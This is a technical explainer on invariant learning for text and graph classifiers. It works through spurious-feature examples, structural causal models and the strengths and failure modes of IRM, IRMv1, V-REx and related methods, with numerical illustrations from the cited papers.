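# Separating Causal from Spurious Features in Text and Graph Models by Invariant Learning

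## Spurious features, environments and the causal models behind them

Invariant learning is a family of methods for training classifiers that keep working when the data change. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. It learns from labelled examples, in which some features bear on the label and others only happen to occur with it. Ordinary training does not separate the two. If the features that only happened to occur with a label later appear with different labels, a classifier that relied on them fails, sometimes performing worse than chance. Invariant learning tries to prevent this by keeping only the features whose relation to the label stays the same across data sources. This is harder for text and graphs because the candidate features are not listed in advance, so the method has to find them in the wording of a review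 or the connections in a network.

An actor's name is one such feature. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted "Morgan Freeman" into film reviews as a sign of positive sentiment and "Adam Sandler" as a sign of negative sentiment, at a fixed rate of 5%, and trained an ordinary sentiment classifier on the result. Its accuracy on unmodified test reviews was 75.9%. Adding an actor's name to the same reviews left the reviewers' opinions unchanged, but accuracy rose to 87.0% when the name matched the review's sentiment and fell to 57.4% when it did not.

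The standard graph case is artificial too. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs*, describe a task in which each graph contains a small motif, say a "house" or a cycle, attached to a larger base, and the label names the motif. In the training data the house usually occurs together with a hexagon, so a network can do well by looking for hexagons. On a benchmark of this design, ordinary training reached a test accuracy of 59.5% at the weakest bias and 49.6% at the strongest. The same training on randomly shuffled data reached 88.7%. (The test graphs also differed in size from the training graphs, so the bias does not account for the whole gap.)

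The name and the hexagon are spurious features because they predict the label in the training data, but their relation to the label changes in other data. Relying on such a feature is called using a shortcut. An invariant feature, such as the reviewer's judgement or the house, has the same relation to the label in every environment under consideration. The relevant test is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data distributed differently from the training data.

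### From a graph or a sentence to a prediction

A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers for every node, such as a code for the type of atom. Each layer then recomputes the numbers at a node u from those at u and at its neighbours:

h_u(k) = σ( W_k · a({ h_v(k−1) : v is u or a neighbour of u }) )

Here a is an aggregation such as the mean, W_k is a matrix learned in training, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After three layers, each node's vector reflects everything within three steps of it. A readout, often the sum or the mean over all nodes, combines these vectors into one vector for the whole graph, and a classifier turns that vector into a label. A text encoder works similarly. It splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token using the other tokens as context, and averages these vectors. The actor experiment used DistilBERT,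 a small pretrained language model that outputs 768 numbers per review. A weighted sum of those numbers gives a score, and a score above zero means "positive".

Both routes end in pooling, which averages the hexagon's nodes with the house's nodes, and the actor's name with "dull" or "moving", so the final classifier receives a blend. A more powerful network does not fix this. Chen and colleagues (2022) tried deeper GNNs and GNNs that can distinguish more kinds of graph, and found that both remained sensitive to the shifts. The deeper networks often lost accuracy more sharply as the bias grew, plausibly because extra rounds of neighbour averaging spread the spurious signal over the whole graph.

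### Average risk and worst-case risk

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools all n training examples and picks the classifier f with the smallest average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures how far the prediction for input xᵢ is from the true label yᵢ. If future data follow the same distribution as the training data, this is a perfectly sound procedure, since a feature that lowers the loss now will lower it later. The actor's name lowers the loss now. Nothing in the formula counts against it.

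To express what can go wrong, one needs the notion of an environment: a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution Pᵉ(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. It might be one hospital, one website or one year, and an environment label records which one an example came from. The risk Rᵉ(f) is the expected loss of f in environment e. Invariant learning aims at the classifier with the smallest worst-case risk,

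max Rᵉ(f), over all environments e in E_all,

and E_all includes environments that nobody has sampled yet. Such a classifier need not be the best one in any particular environment. It usually gives up some accuracy on the training data in exchange for a floor under its accuracy elsewhere.

Nobody can compute that maximum from data, because the training set covers only a few environments, but the differences between those environments give some information about it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) points out that standard practice discards this information. The handwritten digits behind MNIST, a widely used image dataset, came from different writers under different conditions. The makers of the dataset shuffled the digits so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixes of writers, which also erased the record of which regularities held for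 every writer and which held only for some.

### Structural causal models

Any claim about unseen environments requires an assumption about how environments can differ. In this literature, that assumption is nearly always expressed as a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its direct causes and independent noise. The model can be drawn as a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged, and each intervention produces a new environment.

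Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example with numerical variables:

X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y. Suppose σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, and Y is predicted by least squares in each. Using X₁ alone, the coefficient is 1 in both environments. Using X₂ alone, it is 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. Using both, the weight on X₂ rises from 0.909 to 0.952 and the weight on X₁ falls from 0.091 to 0.048. Only the regression on the cause alone has the same coefficient in both environments. If an intervention on the last equation sets X₂ to a million, every predictor with some weight on X₂ produces absurd values, while the predictor Y = X₁ is unaffected.

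If the equation for Y could change without limit, no training data would help. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore allow only interventions that keep the diagram free of loops, leave the expected value of Y given its direct causes unchanged, and keep the variance of Y given those causes within a finite range.

For graphs, Chen and colleagues (2022) write the model with hidden variables. C is the part of the hidden state that the environment E does not affect, and S is the part that it does. C generates the invariant subgraph G_c (the house, or a functional group in a molecule), S generates the spurious subgraph G_s (the hexagon), and the observed graph G combines them. The label Y depends on C. What remains open is where S comes from, and there are two basic answers, here with the noise terms left out:

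- **FIIF** (fully informative invariant features): Y := f_inv(C), S := f_spu(C, E), G := f_gen(C, S)
- **PIIF** (partially informative invariant features): Y := f_inv(C), S := f_spu(Y, E), G := f_gen(C, S)

Under FIIF, S and E add no information about the label once C is known. The hexagon can predict the label in place of the house, but adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the house. Under PIIF, S depends on the label itself, including whatever part of the label C does not determine, so a learner can improve its training predictions by using S as well as C. This difference depends on the omitted noise, because if C determined Y exactly, S could add nothing under either model. For their PIIF training data, Chen and colleagues (2022) flipped 5% of the labels at random and made the node features depend on the labels after flipping. A network that uses the node features can therefore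 predict some of the flipped labels correctly, which a network that uses only the motif cannot do. Real data may contain both kinds of spurious feature, one that depends on C and another that depends on Y.

Two quantities from information theory make "adds information" precise. The conditional entropy

H(C|Y) = −Σ p(c, y) log₂ p(c|y)

is the uncertainty about C, in bits, that remains on average once Y is known. The mutual information I(C;Y) = H(C) − H(C|Y) is the amount by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about C. It is symmetric, so it equally measures how much C reveals about Y. Chen and colleagues (2022) assume that H(C|Y) ≤ H(S|Y), meaning that graphs with the same label resemble one another at least as closely in their invariant part as in their spurious part. Their method CIGA, which extracts a subgraph and predicts from it alone, needs this assumption, and it is not a harmless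 one.

### Three ways a shortcut gets into text

For text, Grunenwald and colleagues distinguish shortcuts by the process that ties the feature to the label. The actor's name can illustrate each process.

The label may generate the spurious feature. For example, a reviewer who liked the film may praise it by mentioning a favourite actor, so the causal path is sentiment → choice of actor → name in the text. This is the PIIF pattern, since the spurious feature depends on both the label and an environment that determines how reliable the link is. The inserted names in the actor experiment also fit this pattern, because the experimenters chose each name according to the review's label.

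Confounding means that a third variable influences both the feature and the label. For example, a studio may make good films and also keep hiring the same actor (sentiment ← studio → name in the text). Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe a medical version. A research centre trains a classifier to detect a diagnosis from patient records collected at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how common the condition is and in their house style, for instance in the boilerplate that opens each note (diagnosis ← hospital → style). The classifier puts weight on formatting markers and loses accuracy at hospitals outside the training set. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, describes the same pattern with a single parameter, α. In his toy grammar for restaurant reviews, half the sentences are about pizza and half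 about sushi, and a sentence about pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2. In a community with α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, compared with 20% in a community with α = −0.6. The word "delicious" has the same meaning in both communities.

Selection bias creates an association through the way a dataset is assembled, even though neither variable influences the other and they share no cause. In the graph sentiment → kept ← actor, both variables affect whether a review is kept. Suppose there are 100 reviews for each combination of two sentiments and two actors, so the actor does not predict the sentiment. An archive keeps all 200 reviews that are either positive and name actor A or negative and name actor B, but only 50 of the other 200. The actor now predicts the sentiment correctly in 80% of the archived reviews. The FIIF and PIIF equations have no term for this,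 because selection changes only the sampling and leaves the equations that generate the reviews unchanged.

Confounding is the most awkward of the three cases because its consequences depend heavily on which part of the diagram varies between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues consider three possibilities. If only the link from the confounder to the text varies (for example, the studio casts other actors), the shortcut becomes unstable while everything else holds, as an invariance method requires. If the link from the confounder to the label varies, the assumption of a stable label mechanism is false and there may be nothing invariant to find. If both links stay fixed and only the confounder's frequency changes, the causal mechanism is stable, but the best prediction from the text can still shift because the text is only a proxy for an unobserved variable.

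### Stable relations that are not causal

According to a theorem stated by Arjovsky and colleagues, a predictor is invariant across all the environments that valid interventions can produce if and only if it uses only the direct causes of the label. Training data cover only a handful of these environments, however, so a relation can hold in every training environment without being causal.

A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same score can pass a test of invariance, but it is useless. In more interesting cases, the label influences the text. When a program guesses a film's genre from a plot summary, it is reasonable to say that the genre shaped the summary, and that thrillers contain more detectives because of their genre. The vocabulary is then an effect of the label, and the program predicts a cause from its effect ("anti-causal" prediction). Whether the relation is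 stable depends on the class proportions. Suppose a word appears in 40% of thriller summaries and 10% of romance summaries. With equally many of each, a summary containing the word is a thriller with probability 0.8. If only one film in ten is a thriller, Bayes' rule gives 0.04/(0.04 + 0.09), or about 0.31, even though the word is just as common within each genre as before. So an effect of the label can serve as an invariant feature only while the class proportions stay constant.

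Eisenstein separates two often conflated meanings of "spurious", "non-causal" and "non-robust". His test for the causal sense is to edit the sentence. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. By that test, the sentiment of a film review should be invariant to which actors appear in the film, though not statistically independent of them. The two meanings often coincide because how often things occur together changes more readily from one setting to another than word meanings do, but this is only a tendency and cannot be confirmed from a dataset alone. Eisenstein concludes that calling a correlation spurious always requires domain knowledge, which seems hard to avoid. Below, "spurious" and "invariant" refer to stability across environments, and a causal interpretation requires a separate argument.

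### The two-feature example

A model with two features reproduces the failure exactly. Arjovsky and colleagues chose its error rates for a dataset of coloured digits, and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduced it to this form. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The invariant feature X₁ is Y with its sign flipped with probability 0.25. The spurious feature X₂ is Y with its sign flipped with probability 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. Given the label, the two features err independently. The environments are equally large, so the spurious feature is wrong 15% of the time in the pooled data.

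Under squared loss, the best prediction from the pooled data is the expected value of Y given both features. Take the case where X₁ = +1 and X₂ = −1. If the true label is +1, the invariant feature is right and the spurious one wrong, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. If the true label is −1, it is the other way round, with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125. The label is therefore +1 with probability 0.1125/0.325 = 0.346, and the expected value of Y is 2 × 0.346 − 1, or about −0.308. The same calculation for the other cases gives the whole ERM solution:

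| | X₂ = +1 | X₂ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = +1 | 0.889 | −0.308 |
| X₁ = −1 | 0.308 | −0.889 |

Every entry has the same sign as X₂, so the predicted label follows the spurious feature even when the invariant feature disagrees. The invariant feature affects only how confident the prediction is. Following the spurious feature is more accurate on the training data, where the two features disagree on 32.5% of the examples and the spurious one is correct in about 65% of those.

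The ERM classifier thus has the same accuracy as the spurious feature, which is 90% in one training environment, 80% in the other and 85% overall. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature gets 75% in both. If the spurious feature's error rate rises to 0.9 in a new environment, ERM's accuracy falls to 10%, while the invariant classifier still gets 75%. Kamath and colleagues report a squared loss (with the conventional factor of one half) of 0.985 for ERM in the new environment, compared with 0.375 for the invariant predictor and 0.5 for one that always outputs zero.

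The damage depends on how much the environment changes. ERM's accuracy is one minus the spurious feature's error rate, so it beats the invariant classifier as long as that rate stays below 25%. Keeping the shortcut would be right if future environments were known to resemble the training ones. The spurious feature is still informative in the new environment, and anyone who knew about the reversal could invert it and score 90%. But the reversal cannot be predicted from the training data, where the spurious feature's error rate is 10% in one environment and 20% in another, while the other feature's error rate is 25% in both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the first method in the next section, is designed to exploit this difference in stability between the two features.

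Neural networks behave much as the arithmetic predicts. In the coloured-digit version, the digit's shape is the invariant feature and its colour, red or green, is the spurious one. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network on it with ERM and measured 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the reversed one. No rule based on shape and colour can exceed 85% in training, so the network must have memorised some of the label noise. Its test accuracy was higher than the 10% that colour alone would give, which suggests that it relied on shape over colour for some images. A network that saw the same digits in greyscale scored 73.5% on the training environments and 73.0% on the reversed one.

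Arjovsky and colleagues built the coloured digits by starting from the digit, deriving a label from it and flipping that label 25% of the time, so the invariant feature causes the label. In the equations of Kamath and colleagues, the label comes first and the invariant feature is a noisy copy of it. Both constructions give the same joint distribution of the two features and the label, so data from these environments, however plentiful, cannot be used to tell which construction produced it.

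Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, adapt the example to graphs. In their "two-piece graphs", one noisy copy of the label selects the invariant subgraph, another selects the spurious subgraph, and a random assembly joins the two. The house and the hexagon can serve as these subgraphs. This is a PIIF model because the spurious piece depends on the label and the environment. It also violates the entropy assumption of the 2022 paper, so CIGA's guarantee does not cover it. CIGA requires the invariant piece's entropy given the label, H(C|Y), to be smaller than the spurious piece's, H(S|Y). Here H(C|Y) is 0.81 bits, because the invariant piece is wrong 25% of the time, and H(S|Y) is only 0.61 bits, because the spurious piece is wrong 15% of the time in the pooled data.

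## Invariant risk minimisation and when its penalty works

IRM turns this difference in stability into a training objective. It divides a classifier into a representation Φ, which maps the input to a set of features, and a final classifier w, which maps those features to a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation on which a single w is the best possible choice in every training environment:

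minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,
such that w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Under squared or logistic loss, the best classifier on top of Φ depends only on the expected label given Φ(X). The constraints therefore require each value of Φ(X) to have the same expected label in every environment where it occurs.

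The two-feature example has only four possible inputs, so a representation amounts to a way of grouping them. Grouping them by the invariant feature satisfies the constraint, since the expected label is 0.5 for one group and −0.5 for the other in both environments, whereas grouping them by the spurious feature gives expected labels of ±0.8 in one environment and ±0.6 in the other, which violates it. Kamath and colleagues computed the expected label for all 15 non-empty sets of inputs and found that only two predictors satisfy the constraint, one that uses the invariant feature alone and one that always outputs zero. IRM selects the invariant predictor because it has the lower risk.

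The simpler approach of minimising the worst risk among the training environments does not find the invariant feature. The spurious feature is right at least 80% of the time in both training environments, so it is more accurate than the invariant feature in the worst case as well as on average. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a classifier that minimises the worst training risk is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. This makes the approach equivalent to ERM with different weights, and just as prone to learning shortcuts.

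### From the constraint to a gradient penalty

Solving the two-level problem exactly requires finding the best w in every environment for each candidate Φ, which is impractical when Φ is a neural network. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty that measures how far w is from the optimum in each environment.

The obvious measure, the distance between w and the best classifier for that environment, works badly as a penalty because it can be discontinuous. In the earlier numerical example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. If the representation is X₁ together with c·X₂, the least-squares coefficient on c·X₂ grows as c shrinks. With σ² = 10 the coefficient is 0.909/c, which is 9.09 at c = 0.1 and 90.9 at c = 0.01. The penalty is zero at c = 0, the representation that IRM is supposed to find, but very large for c close to 0, so gradient descent cannot approach that point.

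A better measure is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation that defines the least-squares solution, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY]. It is smooth in c and is zero exactly when w is optimal. Up to a constant, the difference is the gradient of the expected squared loss with respect to w, so for any convex loss we can use the squared length of the gradient of the risk with respect to w.

This leaves a loophole. Dividing Φ by a large number and multiplying w by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the gradient. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w at the number 1, so that Φ outputs the prediction itself. IRMv1 is then

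minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ( d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ] over Φ

The derivative measures whether slightly scaling all the scores up or down by the same factor would lower the loss in environment e. The penalty is zero when no such rescaling would help in any environment. With λ = 0 the objective is ERM, and a larger λ enforces the condition more strictly. The objective is not convex, and Φ = 0 always has zero penalty, so the result can depend on where training starts.

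### The penalty on the two-feature example

With logistic loss, a classifier outputs a score, or logit, and its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−score·Y)). A classifier that uses a single feature outputs +s or −s, depending on the feature's sign. If the feature is wrong with probability p, the risk is

R(s) = (1 − p)·log(1 + e^(−s)) + p·log(1 + e^s)

Its derivative is q(s) − (1 − p), where q(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it predicts. The risk is lowest where this derivative is zero, at s = ln((1 − p)/p). For the invariant feature, this value is ln 3 (about 1.10) in both environments. For the spurious feature, it is ln 9 (about 2.20) where the error rate is 10% and ln 4 (about 1.39) where it is 20%, so no single s minimises the risk in both environments.

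Replacing s with w·s and differentiating at w = 1 gives s·(q(s) − (1 − p)), which IRMv1 squares. This derivative is zero in both environments for the invariant classifier, which has s = ln 3. The best spurious-only classifier for the pooled data has s = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.735 and q(s) = 0.85. Its derivative is 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.9) = −0.087 in one environment and 1.735 × (0.85 − 0.8) = +0.087 in the other. The squares sum to 0.0150.

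| Classifier | Summed risk | Summed penalty | λ above which the invariant classifier has the lower objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature only | 1.125 | 0 | – |
| Spurious feature only, pooled | 0.845 | 0.0150 | 18.6 |
| Both features, pooled | 0.709 | 0.0067 | 62 |

The invariant classifier's risk is 0.279 higher than the spurious-only classifier's, so the threshold is 0.279/0.0150, or about 18.6. It rises to about 19.5 if the spurious-only classifier is rescaled to reduce its penalty. The third classifier, which ERM would learn with logistic loss, is harder for the invariant classifier to beat because it has both a lower risk and a lower penalty than the spurious-only one.

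Even with λ above 62, the purely invariant classifier does not exactly minimise IRMv1. A tiny weight on the spurious feature lowers the risk in proportion to that weight, while the penalty grows only with its square, so for any finite λ a small enough weight lowers the total objective. At λ = 1,000, the best linear combination has a weight of about 1.2 on the invariant feature and 0.16 on the spurious one. The predicted label then follows the invariant feature, and the spurious feature affects only the confidence.

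Raising λ without limit does not solve this when the data are finite. Kamath and colleagues simulated sampling error by slightly changing the features' error rates in three environments, for example from 25% to 24.5% and from 10% to 10.5%. The limiting form of IRMv1 finds the invariant predictor when the rates are exact, but with the perturbed rates no useful predictor meets the condition exactly, so it returns the predictor that always outputs zero. λ must be large enough to suppress the shortcut but small enough that sampling noise does not rule out useful predictors, and there is no established way to choose it.

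### The coloured digits

The original demonstration used Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit version of the example. A network trained with IRMv1 reached 70.8% accuracy on the training environments and 66.9% on the reversed one, where ERM had reached 17.1% and the greyscale network 73.0%. Arjovsky and colleagues noticed that the relation between the network's output and the label still differed between environments at extreme output values, which had few examples.

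This result is weaker evidence of practical usefulness than it appears. Kamath and colleagues point out that the IRMv1 network was selected from many with random settings because its lowest accuracy across all the environments, including the test environment, was the highest. The ERM settings were arbitrary. Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with random settings and squared loss. IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ERM, so the penalty did have an effect. But the IRMv1 network with the lowest training objective did worse on the test environment than a constant output of zero, so one could not tell from the training data which runs had succeeded.

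### Too few environments

The example has one spurious feature and two environments, but a text encoder's 768-dimensional output may have dozens of spurious directions. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study what happens as the number of spurious features grows. In their model, the label is ±1, and the invariant and spurious features are Gaussian with means proportional to the label. The mean and variance of the spurious features change from one environment to the next. The input is a function of all the features.

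If that function is linear, IRM's success depends on whether there are more environments than spurious dimensions. If there are, then barring degenerate cases, every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier ignores the spurious features. If there are not, and the spurious means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint, uses spurious features and has a lower risk than the invariant predictor, so the invariant predictor is not IRM's optimum.

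For example, two spurious features might each have variance 1, with positive-class means of (3, 1) in one environment and (1, 3) in the other. The best coefficient for a Gaussian feature with means ±m and variance v is 2m/v. For the first feature alone, this is 6 in one environment and 2 in the other, so IRM rejects it. But the sum of the two features divided by √2 has mean 2.83 and variance 1 in both environments, so its best coefficient is the same in both. This combination predicts the label with 99.8% accuracy in training. In a new environment with means (1, −3), its mean is −1.41 and its accuracy falls to 8%. If that environment had been in the training set, the combination would have failed the constraint.

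Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved a related guarantee for linear regression. For d input dimensions and a representation of rank r, it requires roughly d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, which is seven for d = 10 and r = 5. They called this requirement pessimistic, and in their regression experiments IRMv1 did well with three environments and ten non-causal dimensions. This does not contradict the threshold, because the spurious features in those experiments probably lacked the independent variation that the negative result assumes. The environments differed only in their noise levels, and the weights linking the label to the non-causal features stayed the same.

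V-REx, which penalises the variance of the risks across environments instead of a gradient, does not help here. The sum of the two features has the same distribution given the label in both training environments, so the risks are equal and their variance is zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their theorems to V-REx and similar objectives.

Another reply is to add a penalty on the conditional entropy H(Φ(X)|Y), which measures the information in the representation that the label does not explain. If features are independent given the label, their conditional entropies add up, so including a spurious feature alongside an invariant one increases the penalty. But in the two-feature example the spurious feature has the lower conditional entropy, so the penalty favours it, and the invariance condition has to rule it out, which it may not do with too few environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues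 show that a predictor using only spurious features can satisfy the IRM constraint and have a lower error than the invariant predictor. A conditional-entropy penalty helps in such a case only under CIGA's assumption that the invariant part has the lower conditional entropy.

### Where IRM and IRMv1 disagree

The only change to the classifier that IRMv1 tests is multiplying every score by the same number. The full IRM constraint covers any change, including a separate adjustment for each value of Φ, so a representation can pass the IRMv1 test and fail the IRM constraint.

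Kamath and colleagues give an example with the same two features and different error rates. The invariant feature is now wrong 10% of the time, and the spurious one 20% or 25% of the time. Write the predictor as w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, and let a = 0.8 and bₑ be the correlations of the two features with the label. Under squared loss, the IRMv1 derivative is zero in environment e when

w₁² + w₂² + 2·w₁w₂·a·bₑ = w₁·a + w₂·bₑ

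Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for the other leaves 2·w₁w₂·a = w₂. This holds if w₂ = 0, which gives the invariant predictor or the zero predictor, or if w₁ = 1/(2a), in which case w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)). With a = 0.8, the second case gives w₁ = 0.625 and w₂ = ±0.331. These extra solutions do not depend on bₑ, so they satisfy the condition for every possible error rate of the spurious feature, and adding environments cannot eliminate them.

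The solution with positive w₂ has the lowest training risk of the four, so IRMv1 converges to it as λ grows, which makes the classifier rely more on the spurious feature. When the spurious feature's error rate rises to 90%, this solution has a squared loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant predictor.

The extra solutions exist only when the invariant feature's error rate is below 14.6% or above 85.4% under squared loss. Under logistic loss, the corresponding failure occurs below about 7.7%. The running example, at 25%, is outside both ranges, but in a practical task one would hope to find an invariant feature with an error rate of a few per cent, which is inside both. Still, all the predictors in this counterexample output the same labels and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these error rates, IRMv1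 did about as well as ERM.

V-REx does better in this family of examples. Under logistic loss, let u be the size of the score when the two features agree and v the score in the direction of the invariant feature when they disagree. If the invariant feature has error rate α, the difference in risk between two environments is proportional to k(v) − k(u), where

k(m) = (1 − 2α)·log(1 + e^(−m)) − α·m

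For α below one half, k always decreases as m increases. The risks are then equal only if u = v, which means the spurious feature has no influence. So a variance penalty closes this gap at any such error rate, at least for predictors that treat the two classes symmetrically.

V-REx has the weakness that the right classifier may have different risks in different environments. In the earlier regression example, the causal predictor Y = X₁ has a squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because the noise differs. V-REx penalises it for this difference, while the IRMv1 penalty is zero. Text labelled by careful annotators on one site and careless ones on another would cause the same problem.

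The full two-level problem can also select a bad predictor. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and the second has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor because its loss is lower there. But as θ approaches one third, that predictor's loss approaches 0.5, the loss from always predicting zero.

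### Representations that reveal the environment

The IRM constraint compares environments only at values of Φ(X) that occur in more than one of them. If Φ(X) reveals which environment each input came from, no such values exist, so the constraint makes no comparisons.

Suppose each input in the two-feature example carried a marker of its source, such as a hospital's boilerplate. A network could use the marker to give the spurious feature a score of ln 9 in one environment and ln 4 in the other. Each score is optimal in its own environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is exactly zero. The summed risk is 0.825, below even the 0.845 of the pooled spurious-only classifier, and no value of λ gives the invariant classifier a lower IRMv1 objective.

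In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a version of Colored MNIST to provoke this failure. One class makes up 90% of the first training environment and 10% of the second, and three colours carry information about both the class and the environment. A parameter ρ sets the strength of these links. The original Colored MNIST could not expose the problem because its two training environments have the same class proportions and similar colours. Guo and colleagues selected their models using only data from the training environments.

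As a remedy, they add a term that pushes the representations of examples with the same label towards the same distribution in every environment. In one version, a second network tries to guess the environment from the representation and the label, and the representation is trained to make it fail. A representation that encodes the environment violates this condition directly. The test accuracies were:

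| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| IRMv1 | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Matching alone (adversarial) | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRMv1 with adversarial matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| ERM on greyscale digits | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The combination recovers most of the lost accuracy at ρ = 0.8 and none of it at ρ = 0.9. Balancing the classes within each environment did not help IRMv1. Matching also assumes that the invariant features have the same distribution within each class in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues note that such methods fail if, for example, the mix of digits changes between environments.

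The non-linear theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues relies on a similar lack of comparisons. They draw a ball around the mean of the spurious features in each training environment. Their representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, with the ERM classifier on top. In high dimensions, nearly all the training data fall inside the balls. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of radius, the bound on the fraction outside is e^(−12.5), or about four in a million. The penalty is therefore tiny, and almost every training prediction matches the invariant predictor's.

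A new environment with a sufficiently distant mean falls almost entirely outside the balls, so the classifier behaves like ERM there. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, its error rate exceeds roughly 97.5%. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists and has a nearly optimal objective, but not that gradient descent would find this rather contrived function. A low objective alone therefore cannot guarantee good performance in new environments unless the training environments cover the range of future ones, in which case ERM would probably do well too.

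### Exact labels and memorised labels

Most of the examples so far are PIIF. For an FIIF example, suppose X₁ causes Y with 25% label noise, and X₂ is X₁ with its sign flipped 10% or 20% of the time. With enough data, ERM ignores X₂, because the expected label given both features depends only on X₁.

IRMv1 can fail to remove a spurious feature X₂ when the invariant feature X₁ determines the label exactly. Suppose Y = X₁ and the score is 10·X₁ + X₂. The score has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 9 on every training example, so its risk and IRMv1 penalty are close to zero in both environments. The same is true of 10·X₁, so neither term of the objective gives a meaningful reason to drop X₂. If X₂ can grow, as a count of hexagons can, a new environment with X₂ = −20 turns a correct score of +10 into −10.

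IB-IRM addresses this case by adding an information-bottleneck term, which penalises the entropy of the representation. The score 10·X₁ takes two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. Adding X₂ raises the entropy to 1.61 bits in the pooled data without improving the predictions, so the term removes X₂. The bottleneck term cannot replace the invariance penalty, because it does not distinguish between the invariant and spurious features in the PIIF example, which each have an entropy of 1 bit. Entropy is hard to estimate for a continuous representation, so a common substitute is the representation's variance.

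A large network can create the same situation on noisy data by memorising the labels. An example with a score of size m in the direction of its label contributes −m/(1 + e^m) to the IRMv1 derivative. The magnitude of this contribution is 0.27 at m = 1, 0.03 at m = 5 and 0.0005 at m = 10. Once the network fits every training example with a wide margin, the derivative is almost zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses. Guo and colleagues derive the squared-loss version, in which the penalty is exactly zero when the outputs equal the labels. They count this as a desired solution, which it is if the invariant features determine the label, but a network that has memorised its training labels also has zero penalty.

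V-REx has the same problem, since risks that are all zero have no variance. An entropy penalty remains active, but it does not identify which features are spurious. The original experiment avoided the problem partly because its networks were small, with at most 511 units in each hidden layer, and were trained for 501 steps with a penalty on large weights. Their 70.8% training accuracy shows that they had not memorised the flipped labels. Large pretrained models that can fit a whole training set lack this protection.

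### When the two-level problem is optimal

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that under certain conditions every solution of the two-level problem minimises the worst-case risk over all environments. They split the input into an invariant part X₁ and a remainder X₂, and count as an environment any distribution in which the label depends on X₁ in the same fixed way. They assume no linear or Gaussian structure. Their definition of invariance is somewhat stricter than the original, because the whole distribution of the label given Φ(X) must match across environments, not only its expected value.

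For classification, the theorem needs the following conditions:

- Every continuous representation that is invariant across the training environments is also invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every possible value of X₁.
- The representation has more dimensions than X₁.
- At least two labels remain possible for every value of X₁.

For regression, the last condition is replaced by a requirement that the label's distribution vary continuously with X₁. The proof is consistent with the bad choice between two invariant predictors described above, because that example depends on a narrow family of environments. Here the family is so broad that any representation using X₂ fails in some environment. The last condition excludes the exact-label case in which the bottleneck term was needed.

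The main difficulty is the condition that invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that no sufficient conditions for this are known in their general setting. They also assume that the two-level problem is solved exactly and do not cover IRMv1, so their proof does not resolve the gradient penalty's flaws.

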